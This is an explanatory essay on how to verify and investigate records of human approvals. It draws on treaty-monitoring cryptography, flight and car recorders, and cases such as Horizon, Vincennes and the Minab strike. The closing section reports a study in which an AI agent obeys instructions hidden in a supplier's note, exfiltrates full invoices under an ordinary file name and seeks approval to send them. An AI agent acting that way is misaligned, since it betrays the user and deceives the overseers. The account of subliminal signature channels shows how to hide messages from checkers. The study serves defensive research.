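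Sandia had also considered building one key from secret numbers that each party contributed, but dropped the idea because the equipment was hard to trust. With separate boxes, the parties can even use different signature methods. Simmons's 1988 paper *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy* calls the result "a complete technical solution", in which each participant has to trust only the part it supplied.

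This claim rests on the paper's large assumption that the sensor works. The paper considers only attempts to forge, change or resend the sensor's data. The three boxes would sign a false reading if someone shook the seismometer.

### Hidden messages in valid signatures

Signatures can also leak secrets, a problem that came to light through an American plan to count missiles. Simmons (1998) recalls in *The history of subliminal channels* that in 1978 the United States was considering a way to let the Soviet Union verify how many Minuteman missiles were in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos held them. According to Anderson's *Nuclear Command and Control* (2020), a chapter of a security textbook, trucks would move 100 missiles among the silos at random, so the Soviets would have to destroy all 1,000 silos to be sure of hitting every missile. A Soviet sensor in each silo would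 sign a single bit, meaning "missile" or "no missile", and an American facility would forward it to Moscow.

If the sensor could hide ten more bits in each message, it could identify its silo, because ten bits can distinguish 1,024 places. Simmons found that a signature can hide these bits and called this hidden route a subliminal channel.

The simplest version hides one bit. Suppose the sensor has two private keys that match the same public key. The Americans check a signature with the public key, and it passes whichever private key the sensor used. The Russians know both private keys, so they can work out which one the sensor used and read that choice as a 0 or a 1.

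Some signature methods can hide much more because they use a fresh random number for each signature. Simmons (1985), in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*, showed how a hidden message can take the place of that number in a method invented by Taher ElGamal. Here p is a large prime number, g is a public number, u is the private key, and "mod" means the remainder after division. To sign a message m, the signer picks a random number r and computes two numbers, x and y, from these equations:

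x = gʳ (mod p)

m = ux + ry (mod p − 1)

To smuggle out a hidden message, the signer uses it as r. Anyone who knows u can then recover it:

r = (m − ux) ÷ y (mod p − 1)

For example, take p = 23, g = 5, u = 3 and m = 10, and let the hidden message be 7. The signature is then x = 17 and y = 13. The receiver multiplies 3 by 17 to get 51, which leaves a remainder of 7 after division by 22. Subtracting this from 10 gives 3. Dividing by 13 modulo 22 is the same as multiplying by 17, so the receiver gets 51 again, whose remainder is the hidden 7. Someone without u sees only a valid signature on the number 10.

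According to Simmons, the most popular signature methods could potentially conceal a couple of hundred bits by 1998. Even a device that has to use random numbers can hide a few bits by trying different numbers until part of the signature matches the message. Hiding ten bits would take about 1,000 tries.

Anderson's remedy is to use a method that allows only one valid signature per message, such as RSA without random numbers. A maker's promise that its device computes the "random" number from the message by a fixed rule isn't enough, because someone with only the public key can't check it. But NIST plans to retire RSA along with other older methods.

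The plan never went into effect. *Revisited the mystery of the faulty disarmament protocol* (2018), a blog post by Klaus Schmeh, reports that Simmons attributed this to cost rather than the leak, and that the US National Security Agency thought the leak would be easy to prevent in practice. A reader of the blog doubted that the missiles were Minutemen. *On The Limits of Steganography* (Anderson and Petitcolas, 1998) reports that Simmons wanted academics to work on the leak problem while the application was still classified, so in 1983 he presented it as a puzzle about two prisoners who plan an escape in letters that a warden reads.

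A glass box could leak in the same way, even if it only computed hashes. Each hash includes a secret random value to stop anyone from guessing a short record, and the box could try about 1,000 such values until the first ten bits of the hash encoded the console's location. The inspected state can prevent this by supplying the random value itself and recomputing each hash before the hash leaves the base. This does not weaken the inspector's check, because the state still cannot find another record that fits the same hash.

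### How the test-ban network protects its data

The 1996 test-ban treaty has a monitoring network of 321 stations, according to Berkeley Lab's *Cybersecurity for Nuclear Arms Control Monitoring and Safeguards Projects*. The network relies on digital signatures that many countries can check. A 1996 Sandia paper, *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty*, recommended public keys because so many parties would use the data. It also recommended signatures at every critical station.

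Sandia National Laboratories' *Authentication of Data from the International Monitoring System (IMS)* (2014) describes how monitoring stations signed their data at the time. A security token at each station generated the private and public keys. The station uploaded the public key to a certificate authority, from which other countries could obtain the station's certificate. The station then attached a signature to each frame, a short block of data. The international data centre and the national centres checked the signatures. When searching for explosions, the international centre excluded any data that failed the check. A published list showed which certificates were no longer valid.

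Commands to the stations needed signatures too. Otherwise, an attacker could change how the instrument took measurements without touching the recorded data, for example by ordering a false calibration. The equipment stood in a locked vault or building with an intrusion switch, and the station reported the switch's state to the data centre.

None of this would reveal a station that signed false measurements from the start. The network also monitored each station's background readings for sudden changes and compared its signals with those from other stations. Waves from an underground explosion reach stations in many countries, and each station should record them at a time that fits its distance from the explosion, so a state would have to alter all these records consistently to hide it. The comparison also helps when stations fail to report, as some did after the 2019 explosion in Russia.

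The network had its own weaknesses. It signed data with ECDSA, an elliptic-curve method that uses a random number for each signature, which can be exploited to hide messages. Hidden messages matter less at a station whose location everyone knows than in a missile silo. The undisclosed weakness that US agencies announced in December 2026 may also affect ECDSA. A security review, *Initial CTBT international monitoring system security findings and recommendations* (1996), warned that the international data centre might be a single point of failure. Stations outside the network can provide a further check, but GCN (2021) reported that Greek researchers had found ways to interrupt and even falsify data from networked seismic sensors.

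### What does not carry over to approvals

If a console's record shows that an operator approved a drone strike at 14:02, no instrument in another country can confirm it, because a human decision produces no physical signal that can be detected from abroad. The closest thing to such a signal is the radio command to the drone. A rival's listening post might pick up that command, but an automatic system could send the same one.

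Signing boxes on a strike console would therefore depend much more on the sensors in front of them than the boxes in a seismic station do. If the boxes sign only a hash that the state's computer gives them, they reveal nothing secret, but they will also sign the hash of a fake film. If they take the picture directly from the camera over the operator's hands, the state has less opportunity to substitute a film, but the boxes see secret equipment and the target, which makes spying easier. Inspectors have faced this problem before. A Sandia researcher told R&D World that when they lose control of too much of a measurement, "it becomes difficult to trust its authenticity".

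Signing the data before the state censors it can reduce the conflict. *Novel Authentication of Monitoring Data* (Benz, Tolk and Tanner, 2014) describes a device called the Red Box for use around nuclear warheads. It checks that data came from an authentic sensor, signs it and passes it to the inspected state, which can remove secrets before the inspector sees the rest. The inspector can still confirm that the remaining data is authentic. On a strike console, a similar box could let a state black out the drone's position while leaving the operator's hands visible. A rule would still have to limit what the state may remove, because otherwise the state could black out the hands too.

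A message counter is easier to adopt. Sandia National Laboratories (2019) presented a sensor design that numbers each signed message one higher than the last. If a glass box did the same and the treaty body received records 41, 42 and 44, the treaty body would know that record 43 was missing. The counter would not reveal an attack that the box never detected, and it would disclose the pace of operations.

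### Examining the equipment together

A signature provides little assurance if the device that made it was rigged. In *Authentication in Arms Control*, Tolk (2015) therefore uses "authentication" to mean checking both that the equipment reports accurately and that the data came from that equipment unaltered and at the right time.

For the seismic stations, engineers proposed that one side build several devices and the other take a random sample apart, according to Anderson. Suppose a state delivers 100 glass boxes, and inspectors dismantle 50 of them and install the rest. The inspectors have a 50% chance of finding a single rigged box, and a 97% chance of finding at least one if the state has rigged five. Checking a few consoles already in service would give much worse odds, and boxes that only store hashes and times should be cheap enough to sacrifice. If the inspectors also decide at random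 which box goes to which console, the state can't choose where a rigged box ends up. The same method works when the inspectors' side builds the boxes and the inspected state looks for hidden transmitters.

The odds hold only if whoever opens a rigged box recognises that it is rigged. A flaw in the chip's design would be in all 100 boxes and might look normal in each. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists checking whether a scanned chip matches its published design as an unsolved research problem.

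After choosing a box, the two sides would seal it before it generates its key. Anderson says the seismic stations needed this order because a state could otherwise disown a record by claiming that an official who knew the key had defected. This order also means no government has to hold the key. But both sides then depend on one box, whereas Simmons's chain lets each side depend on its own. Cautious states could combine the two approaches by having each side's box generate its own key after a joint inspection.

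A trusted intermediary could supply one of the boxes in the chain, as Simmons's arbiter would have done, and confirm that a record had all the right signatures. But Simmons notes that an arbiter can certify only that the authorised sender could have sent a message, not that it did.

Delaying disclosure is another compromise, but one side has to trust the other in the meantime. In the 1972 scheme, the Soviets would have waited moments for the key before they could check whether a message concealed anything. Under Altmann's proposal for drones, the inspectors would wait about a year for the recording, which gives the state more time to lose the original.

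Governments may also agree on equipment that reassures them but does not work very well. *Security Theater in Future Arms Control Regimes*, a paper by specialists who test security devices, reports that they often find such measures in nuclear safeguards, but that a show of security can help build trust between the parties. A weak recorder of approvals could do harm, because a forged record from a jointly approved device would be more convincing than one from an ordinary console.

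### Several kinds of evidence at once

Recent proposals for checking AI agreements are designed not to depend on any single device. Baker and colleagues, who interviewed 18 experts, describe six layers for detecting violations that use thousands of AI chips for months, such as a forbidden training run. They think each layer could eventually verify compliance by itself. The table adds what each layer might look like for a drone strike.

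| Layer | Use in an AI agreement | Possible use for a strike |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips log traces of their work | The console attests to its software |
| Network taps | Devices compare data passing between chips with the declared work | A device on the console's cable records each command |
| Physical sensors | Power meters help show whether the declared work is complete | A sensor on the drone detects each launch |
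| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations | Operators report orders to approve without looking |
| Interviews | Inspectors look for inconsistencies between accounts | Inspectors ask operators to describe an attack |
| National intelligence | Agencies look for hidden data centres | Agencies look for undeclared drones |

Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the three technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. Whistleblower programmes and interviews need little new technology, and they let an operator say whether an approval was a real choice, which no signature can show. The value of these programmes and interviews depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. A forbidden training run might involve a large staff, but an operator and a commander could fake an approval without anyone else.

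Inspectors can also check a computation by repeating it, which they can't do with an operator's decision. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest rerunning part of a declared AI workload in a data centre that both sides trust not to leak it, though they call building such a place "a tall order". A similar facility could still let inspectors watch a strike recording without taking a copy home.

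Scher and Thiergart found that most of the methods they reviewed need years of research, but that inspectors with physical access can often do without those methods. For instance, if someone extracts the key from a chip that reports its own location, the chip's reports can no longer be trusted, but an inspector can still count the chips. Physical access helps less with approvals, because inspectors can establish which consoles and glass boxes exist but not who approved last month's strike.

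### How rarely states accept inspection

It is doubtful that states would allow such visits. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026), an analysis from Uppsala University, covers 128 arms control agreements from 1817 to 2021. Nearly 40% had no oversight. Oversight in the rest ranged from consultation between the parties, to reports that nobody checked, to verification by an independent body. States made 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026 without a successor.

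The figures count agreements from two centuries and do not show that better technology would have changed any of them. By 1988, Sandia believed it had solved the technical side of verifying a test ban, but the treaty is still not in force. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) predicted that states would accept less costly verification for AI than for nuclear weapons because they gave AI security a low priority, but said this might change as the risks became more pressing.

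Wan and colleagues note that the strongest inspection systems arose when undetected cheating would have been disastrous for rivals and they had no other way to discover it. They suggest that willing states negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons without waiting for the major powers, as states did for cluster munitions after 2007. That convention was signed by 111 states, but not by the United States, Russia or China. A similar group could build a joint approval recorder and let its members try to cheat it, though the states most likely to accuse one another of unapproved strikes might not take part.

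## Using recorded data after an accident or a dispute

States that would never give each other access to a strike console already accept a common kind of recorder on airliners. After a crash, these recorders, commonly called black boxes, go to outside investigators. Brömme also proposes a black box for AI agents, but the firm would keep its contents.

### Why aircraft recorders are persuasive

Regulators decide what a flight recorder must contain before anyone knows what will go wrong. A large US airliner built since August 2002 has to record at least 88 measurements, including its airspeed, the movements of its controls and whether the autopilot is engaged. The recorder must keep the last 25 hours of data. Its memory sits in a casing that can withstand a shock of 3,400 times the force of gravity and an hour in a fire at 1,100 °C.

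The rules on who holds a flight recorder after an accident matter as much as its protective casing. Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation, normally gives the investigation to the country where the accident happened and requires its investigators to be independent. The countries that registered, designed and built the aircraft can send representatives, who may be present when experts read the recorders. In the United States, the airline must preserve the recorders until the National Transportation Safety Board takes custody of them.

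Even so, recordings get lost. After a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines jet in January 2024, the cockpit voice recorder, which kept only two hours of sound, recorded over the event because nobody cut its power in time. Both recorders on a Jeju Air jet stopped about four minutes before it crashed in South Korea in December 2024.

A recorder may also capture an action and its timing without showing who took it. According to India's preliminary report on the Air India crash of June 2025, both engines' fuel switches moved to "cutoff" about a second apart. On the voice recording, one pilot asks the other why he cut off the fuel, and the other replies that he didn't.

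The system works worst when the investigating state is also the suspect. In January 2020, Iran's air defences shot down a Ukrainian airliner near Tehran, killing all 176 people aboard. Six months later, experts in France read the aircraft's recorders with representatives of several countries present. Iran's investigators blamed a missile operator who, they said, had fired without the required permission from the command. The airliner's recorders could not be used to check this claim, because the Iranian military held any record of the operator's request. Canadian ministers complained that Iran's report contained no hard evidence. The glass boxes that Gubrud and Altmann propose for weapons would have to provide reliable evidence of whether an operator had permission to fire, even when the suspect state holds the records.

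### Person or machine in control of a car

The closest legal precedent for a record of human control comes from automated cars. UN Regulation No. 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane and control its speed while the driver does something else. Each such car must have a data storage system for automated driving. UNECE, the UN commission that oversees the regulation, says one purpose of this storage is to identify when the automated system is in control.

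| Kind of entry | What triggers it |
|---|---|
| Activation | The driver turns the system on |
| Deactivation | The driver uses the off switch, steers, or brakes or accelerates while holding the wheel |
| Request to take over | A planned event such as a motorway exit, an unplanned event, a system failure, or a driver who is unresponsive, absent or unbuckled |
| Reduced driver input | The system weakens or ignores what the driver does with the controls |
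| Emergency manoeuvre | The car starts or finishes braking or swerving to avoid a crash |
| Minimum-risk manoeuvre | The car starts to bring itself to a stop, usually because nobody took over |
| Collision or failure | The car detects a collision, triggers its crash recorder or has a severe fault |

For each entry, the system stores the type of event, the reason (if there is one), the date, and the time to the second. The time must be accurate to within a second. An investigator must also be able to tell which software version was running.

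Suppose the car asks the driver to take over at 14:02:50, the driver grabs the wheel at 14:02:58 and the car detects a collision at 14:02:59. The driver had about eight seconds' warning but very little time in control. The entries leave out fractions of a second, so the gap between the takeover and the collision could be anything from almost zero to almost two seconds, a large uncertainty when judging whether the driver could still have braked. If events have the same recorded time, the entries must at least show which came first.

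The system doesn't have to store the car's speed, its position or any pictures of the road, and it doesn't identify the driver. It may show that the driver failed to respond, but not what a driver who did respond was looking at.

A separate crash recorder covers speed and braking in the last seconds before an impact. The UN regulation on crash recorders, as published on EUR-Lex, excludes the date and time of the event, the car's location and identification number, and information about the driver. An investigator therefore has one record of when control changed and another, without clock times, of how fast the car was going. The first record has an entry for when the crash recorder was triggered, which helps to match the two. Designers of separate recorders for a console and a drone should include a common reference like this from the start.

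The regulation also requires protection against manipulation, but it does not require a hash or a copy that an outsider holds. If the car's maker could alter the entries, a court would need some other way to detect any changes.

UNECE's newer *DSSAD guidance document* adds continuous measurements around events such as collisions, including the car's movements and sensor data. A UN working party has moved this guidance into a new regulation on automated driving. According to UNECE, Sweden's representative asked whether Regulation 157 would be aligned with it. A fuller record matters most when there is no driver to question. SAE International's *J3197_202107 Automated Driving System Data Logger* (2021), an engineering standard, notes that the automated system may then be the only witness of a collision.

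A recorder for approvals could usefully log the machine's requests to the person as well as the person's actions, as Regulation 157 requires. An inspector could then see which targets an operator refused or ignored.

### Crash data that the maker said it did not have

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour, killing 22-year-old Naibel Benavides and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, according to Insurance Journal (2026). Autopilot assists a driver who is supposed to keep watching the road, so Regulation 157 does not cover it.

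Within minutes of the crash, the car sent a package of data to Tesla's servers and deleted its own copy. When lawyers for Angulo and the Benavides family asked for the data, Tesla said it didn't have them. An expert for the plaintiffs later recovered data from the car's computer, including traces of the upload, and Tesla then found the package on its servers. The plaintiffs accused Tesla of hiding evidence, but Tesla said it had made a mistake.

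The design matters more here than the dispute over intent. Deleting the car's copy after an upload saves space, but it left Tesla, the company the plaintiffs were suing, with the only intact copy. The plaintiffs could challenge Tesla's denial only because they had access to the wrecked car's computer and an expert who could read deleted files. A person harmed by an AI agent that runs on a company's own servers would have no such computer to examine.

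The data mattered because control of the car was divided, so a recorder that noted only "person" or "machine" would have been wrong. Autopilot was steering, but McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the system's control of the speed and stopped it from braking. Tesla argued that this made McGee responsible.

In August 2025, a jury found Tesla 33% responsible for the crash. Tesla had to pay $19.5 million in compensation to Benavides's estate, $23.1 million to Angulo, and $200 million in punitive damages, according to Jalopnik's *Tesla Must Pay $243 Million Judgement Over Fatal 2019 Autopilot Crash*. The verdict was about the car's design and Tesla's warnings. The jury also heard about how Tesla handled the data, but the verdict was not a penalty for that.

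Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026. Tesla has claimed that a pretrial agreement caps the punitive damages at three times the compensation, but Electrek (2026) notes that the total would still exceed $100 million. Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, and the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) filed a brief supporting the company on 9 July. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business group that also backs Tesla, lists the appeal as pending (*Benavides v. Tesla, Inc*, 2026).

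US civil procedure makes it hard to punish a party for missing data. Under Rule 37(e) of the federal rules, a judge can tell the jury to assume that lost electronic data were unfavourable only if the party that lost them meant to deprive its opponent of them. The rule doesn't apply if the data can be restored or replaced. A company that says it cannot find a file may therefore face little risk under this rule if the file turns up later, though a judge can punish false statements to the court in other ways.

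### Horizon: entries that looked like a person's

The British Post Office used its data to accuse other people, whereas the company that held the data in the Florida case was defending itself. The Post Office's Horizon system, built by the technology company Fujitsu, recorded each sale, payment and cash transfer at a branch, with the time and the ID of the user logged in at the counter. If the till held less cash than Horizon's total, the Post Office treated the subpostmaster, the self-employed person who ran the branch, as liable for the difference. According to Mayer Brown (2025), more than 900 subpostmasters were convicted of theft, fraud or false accounting based on Horizon data between 1999 and 2015. An Act of Parliament quashed the convictions in May 2024.

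A group of subpostmasters had sued, and the High Court's *Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"* (2019) examined how such errors arose. In one incident, a subpostmaster's screen froze during a transfer of £8,000 between branches. Repeated presses of the enter key made Horizon record the transfer four times, which created a false shortfall of £24,000. A person pressed the key each time but had decided to make only one transfer. An approval system without one-time numbers could repeat a payment in the same way.

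At the Lepton branch, Horizon automatically reversed a customer's bill payment after a connection failed, but the data the Post Office normally consulted suggested that the subpostmaster had reversed it. A Post Office analyst noticed the problem in 2013 and warned that the logs did not show automatic corrections clearly.

The court found that Fujitsu staff could also remotely insert, edit or delete transactions in a branch's accounts without the subpostmaster's knowledge. The Post Office had denied for years that Fujitsu could change accounts remotely. In the older version of Horizon, support staff could insert a transaction at the branch's own counter, where it could look as if the subpostmaster had entered it.

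The Post Office was slow to establish who had this access. Less than a month before the trial, one of its lawyers asked Fujitsu for help with a document setting out the levels of remote access, who had each level and how it was audited (Gribben, 2019, *Email Jonathan Gribben to Matthew Lenton, cc others re Remote access*). Fujitsu's reply described a separate system that recorded some of this access and that the privileged users could not reach. Such a log should be out of those users' reach, but until 2015 this one recorded only when they logged on and off, not what they changed.

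The judge, Peter Fraser, found that bugs could cause false shortfalls and had done so many times. He also found that the original Horizon was not robust and that its 2010 replacement still had serious faults for years. According to Computer Weekly, Fraser called the evidence of two insiders "extremely useful". They were Richard Roll, a former Fujitsu employee, and Fujitsu's chief architect for the Post Office. The architect was the Post Office's own witness, but his testimony hurt its case so much that its lawyers attacked the accuracy of his evidence.

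### The presumption that a computer works

English courts accepted Horizon data so readily partly because they presumed that computers worked properly. Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act required anyone who relied on computer evidence to show that the computer was working properly, as the Law Society Gazette's *PO scandal sparks review of computer rules* explains. After Parliament repealed the section, courts applied the common law, under which they assume that a computer worked properly unless someone produces evidence that it didn't, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025).

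A defendant can legally rebut the presumption, but the evidence for doing so is usually inside the system, and the accuser controls access to it. According to a peer quoted in Hansard (2024), the record of parliamentary debates, the Post Office's position was that subpostmasters had no right to see the data unless they could show what was wrong with it.

The presumption was still in place after Parliament debated it again in 2026. An amendment to the Victims and Courts Bill would have abolished it and let courts admit disputed computer evidence only if they were reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. Its sponsors withdrew it on 10 March after the government offered to change the rules of criminal procedure instead, according to Hansard's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026). One supporter, Lord Arbuthnot, said this left in place "the absurdity" of treating computer evidence as reliable.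 He also cited a minister's letter comparing other countries, including France, where digital evidence must be shown to be reliable and unaltered.

On 1 May, the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, which writes these rules, approved a draft for ministers to discuss with the peers. Its *Minutes* (2026) describe the subject as hearsay and direct evidence from the same computer system. That distinction would have helped at Lepton, because it separates what a person told the computer from what the computer generated itself. But the committee also discussed the "potentially severe consequences" of making prosecutors prove in every case that a computer worked. The committee's next amendments, made on 29 June, left the part on hearsay unchanged. In July, Williams (2026) wrote in *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams* that the five remaining volumes of the public inquiry's report on the scandal were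 still some months away.

The committee's worry is reasonable, since computers produce some of the evidence in almost every trial. One compromise is the proposed US Rule 707, published by U.S. Courts (2025). It would cover machine-generated evidence that is offered without an expert witness but would count as expert evidence if a person gave it. This evidence would have to pass the same reliability test as an expert's opinion, though the output of simple scientific instruments would be exempt. In its May 2026 *Report to the Standing Committee*, the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules put off a decision and planned further study.

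### How to examine a disputed approval

These cases suggest an order of work for someone who has to decide whether a person approved a strike, a payment or an email.

1. Secure the originals. Stop the devices from recording over anything, and hash the files with both sides present. Ask for the copy on the device, the copy on the maker's servers and any backups, because Tesla's first answer turned out to be wrong.
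2. List everyone and everything that could write to the record. This includes support staff, the software's maker and automatic corrections. For each of them, find out whether their entries look different from the operator's and whether a separate log shows what they changed.
3. Compare records from different sources. The bank's list of payments, the drone's own data or a paper receipt can show that an entry is false even if its signature is valid. Two reports drawn from the same database count as one source.
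4. Test the clocks. Compare each clock with an accurate one before anyone resets it, and look for an event that appears in both records. Airliners record when a pilot presses the radio button, so investigators can match the flight data to the voices.
5. Explain the gaps. Find out how the recorder behaves when it loses power, runs out of space or loses its connection, and check whether other devices of the same type have similar gaps.
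6. Decide who bears the burden of proof for whatever is still missing.

The order of the steps matters because an examiner who starts by comparing records may spend weeks on them while a device overwrites the best evidence. Step 2 should come before any accusation. In the press email case, the firm should find out whether a technician or the agent could have created the chat confirmation under Alvarez's name before it asks Alvarez to explain it.

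A judge has to decide for one side even when a record is missing, whereas Zhao and colleagues' auditor can call a claim undecidable and name the missing record. In a dispute with an outsider, losing a record should usually count against the organisation that had a duty to keep it, because that organisation chose the system, controlled the backups and could have given someone else a copy. The organisation could still avoid this by showing that the loss was beyond its control, for example if an enemy had destroyed the console.

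A missing record should not count against an individual who never controlled it. If an armed force accuses an operator of firing without permission and the recording that would settle the matter has disappeared, its absence could count against the state in a treaty inspection. But it should count in the operator's favour in a criminal trial, where the prosecution must prove guilt.

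## Checking the information behind an approval

An examiner may find nothing wrong with the records of a disputed approval even though the operator relied on false information. Suppose an operator approves a missile strike on a truck because the console describes it as an ammunition carrier, when it is delivering water. The operator was at the console, the signature is valid, and no record is missing. The screen correctly showed one missile aimed at one truck, unlike at Bybit, where the screen concealed the action itself. The signature, log and attestation report don't reveal the error, because they would look the same if the truck had been carrying ammunition.

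### Four faults

| Fault | How it could affect the truck | Evidence that could expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated input | An informant invented the ammunition, or software mistook water tanks for shells | The original report or picture, and a source that did not rely on it |
| Outdated input | The truck carried ammunition in May, but the army sold it in June | The date when someone last checked the fact |
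| Omitted alternatives | The software left out a second report that mentioned water, or never offered the option of waiting | A list of everything the software held, and what it displayed |
| Harmful whole built from harmless steps | One officer closed the south road, and another approved attacks on vehicles using the north road, where civilian traffic then had to go | A record that links the two approvals |

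An input can be fabricated without anyone lying. The operator gets the same false information whether an informant invented the ammunition or a program misread an image, although the difference matters when deciding whom to blame. One approval can also have several faults at once.

### What the captain of USS Vincennes was told

On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's computers recorded its sensor data, so the navy's investigators could compare the data with what the crew told Captain Will Rogers. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) sets out the comparison almost minute by minute.

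Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. The missiles hit the plane about seven minutes later. Rogers had known of it as a possible threat for only about three minutes and 40 seconds when he decided to fire.

The crew correctly told Rogers that the aircraft was heading towards the ship, had not answered repeated warnings, and was more than three nautical miles from the centre of its air corridor, though still well inside it. But they also told him, falsely, that it was an Iranian F-14 fighter and that it was descending.

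The first error came from a reading of a transponder, an aircraft radio that answers a challenge with a code. Flight 655 sent an ordinary code throughout the flight, but an operator on Vincennes read a military code that the crew associated with F-14s. The operator had selected the airliner on the display as it took off, and the equipment kept challenging aircraft near the airfield for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew away. The weather that day could carry such signals unusually far, so the reply may have come from a military aircraft on the ground, but the investigators could not confirm this.

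The table compares the recorded altitude with what individual crew members remembered afterwards.

| Distance from the ship | Recorded altitude | A crew member's recollection |
|---|---|---|
| 25 nautical miles | 8,400 feet | 12,000 feet |
| 15 nautical miles | 11,000 feet | 7,700 feet |
| 10 nautical miles, at launch | 12,950 feet | 7,800 feet |
| 8 nautical miles, at impact | 13,500 feet | 7,000 feet |

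The aircraft climbed steadily until the first missile hit it, and the crew of another American ship, USS Sides, also saw it climbing. Rogers received correct altitudes until it was about 15 nautical miles away. Then, 20 to 30 seconds before Rogers decided to fire, a petty officer began to report that it was descending. The large screens Rogers watched could not display altitude. His air-warfare adviser could see the altitude on a console directly in front of him but passed on the petty officer's report without checking it.

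Other information was stale or apparently never reached Rogers. The crew had an airline timetable, but Flight 655 left 27 minutes late. One officer did call out that the aircraft might be commercial, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge this. Aboard Sides, a crew member identified it as a regular flight that sailors associated with pilgrims, and the ship's captain judged it no threat. The published timeline doesn't show either of them telling Rogers.

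### What the tapes could not explain

Investigators could reconstruct every button press by most of the console operators. They could not do this for the air-warfare adviser, the officer directing the ship's weapons or Rogers, who gave the approval, because nobody could extract data from the display system those three used. The record therefore shows the altitude data in the ship's computers but not what Rogers had called up on his own console.

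The tapes also did not show why the petty officer reported a descent. A navy medical team suggested that the petty officer, already convinced that an F-14 was attacking, had unconsciously distorted the data to fit that belief. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the investigation, thought it equally possible that the petty officer had called out distances that others heard as altitudes, or had mixed up the two numbers. These explanations call for different remedies, since better training for stress would not fix a confusing display. Three other crew members supported the report of a descent, but it was unclear whether they had concluded this independently. In one case, investigators traced a remembered altitude of 7,800 feet to 33 seconds after impact, when the airliner was falling.

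Senior officers disagreed about how much the false altitude mattered. General George Crist, who reviewed the findings first, wrote that the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it unlikely to have been decisive. Fogarty wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the computer's data.

The armed forces were investigating themselves and did not have the airliner's flight recorders, so their conclusion that nobody in the navy was culpable deserves some caution. The altitude finding is more convincing because it went against the navy's interest. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* notes that Crowe had at first announced that the plane was diving at between 7,000 and 9,000 feet. Without the tapes, the crew's mistaken memories might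 have remained the official account.

### An old target in Minab

On 28 February 2026, a missile hit a girls' school in Minab, Iran. Senators wrote in a July letter to the Pentagon that the strike had reportedly killed at least 175 people, about 120 of them children (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026). A US military investigation preliminarily found that the United States had carried out the strike, according to two officials cited in The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026).

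Outdated information is the most widely reported explanation for the strike on the Iranian school. The New York Times (2026) and Reuters (2026) reported that old targeting data may have led to the strike, and The Washington Post (2026) described a probable intelligence error on the target list. Satellite pictures showed that the site had gained walls and a separate entrance, according to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. Reviewers who did not compare new pictures with old ones would have had little reason to doubt that it was a military target. They could have approved the correct coordinates without knowing what was there.

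Three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's software for preparing targets had repeatedly prompted people to recheck old intelligence, and that officials ignored the prompts for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). If that is right, the important record is the list of warnings, with the name of whoever dismissed each one.

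AI's role is less clear. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that the Pentagon used the Maven Smart System, a program that combines military data, to identify priority targets and help choose weapons in the campaign against Iran. According to the Ukrainian news outlet Focus, a Bloomberg investigation in September listed Maven alongside outdated data and satellite images in its account of the school strike. But Semafor's sources blamed people, not AI. None of these accounts establishes that Maven proposed the school as a target or ranked it highly.

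An official report might settle this, but the public had not seen one by July, more than 120 days after the strike, according to the Associated Press (2026). Egypt Independent reports that, according to lawmakers, a general from outside US Central Command, which runs operations in the region, submitted a first version in April and the command has held it since. A US official told CNN that further inquiries had caused the delay, because the failures went back years and involved several layers. For now, the evidence about the causes comes mostly from anonymous officials. The evidence about the old data is fairly strong because several large news organisations agree on it.

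### Approving one step of a forbidden plan

AI agents make the fourth fault easy to commit because they may ask for approval at the end of a long series of steps. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only the totals from a set of invoices. The agent follows instructions hidden in a supplier's note and copies the full invoices into a file called report.csv, then asks for permission to send that file to the auditor. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name looks ordinary, so a person who sees only this request has no reason to refuse.

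Hossain and colleagues tested four approval screens on 80 volunteers, 20 for each screen. Each volunteer judged six unsafe and six legitimate requests, which gave 960 decisions. The first screen briefly described the action, and the second gave its exact details. The third added the user's original instruction and a chronological log of every earlier step. The fourth contained the same facts as the third but linked the relevant steps and stated their combined effect: the attachment came from full invoices, and the agent was about to send it to the auditor. The volunteer still had to decide whether this broke the instruction.

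| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Details, instruction and log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| Same facts, with the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

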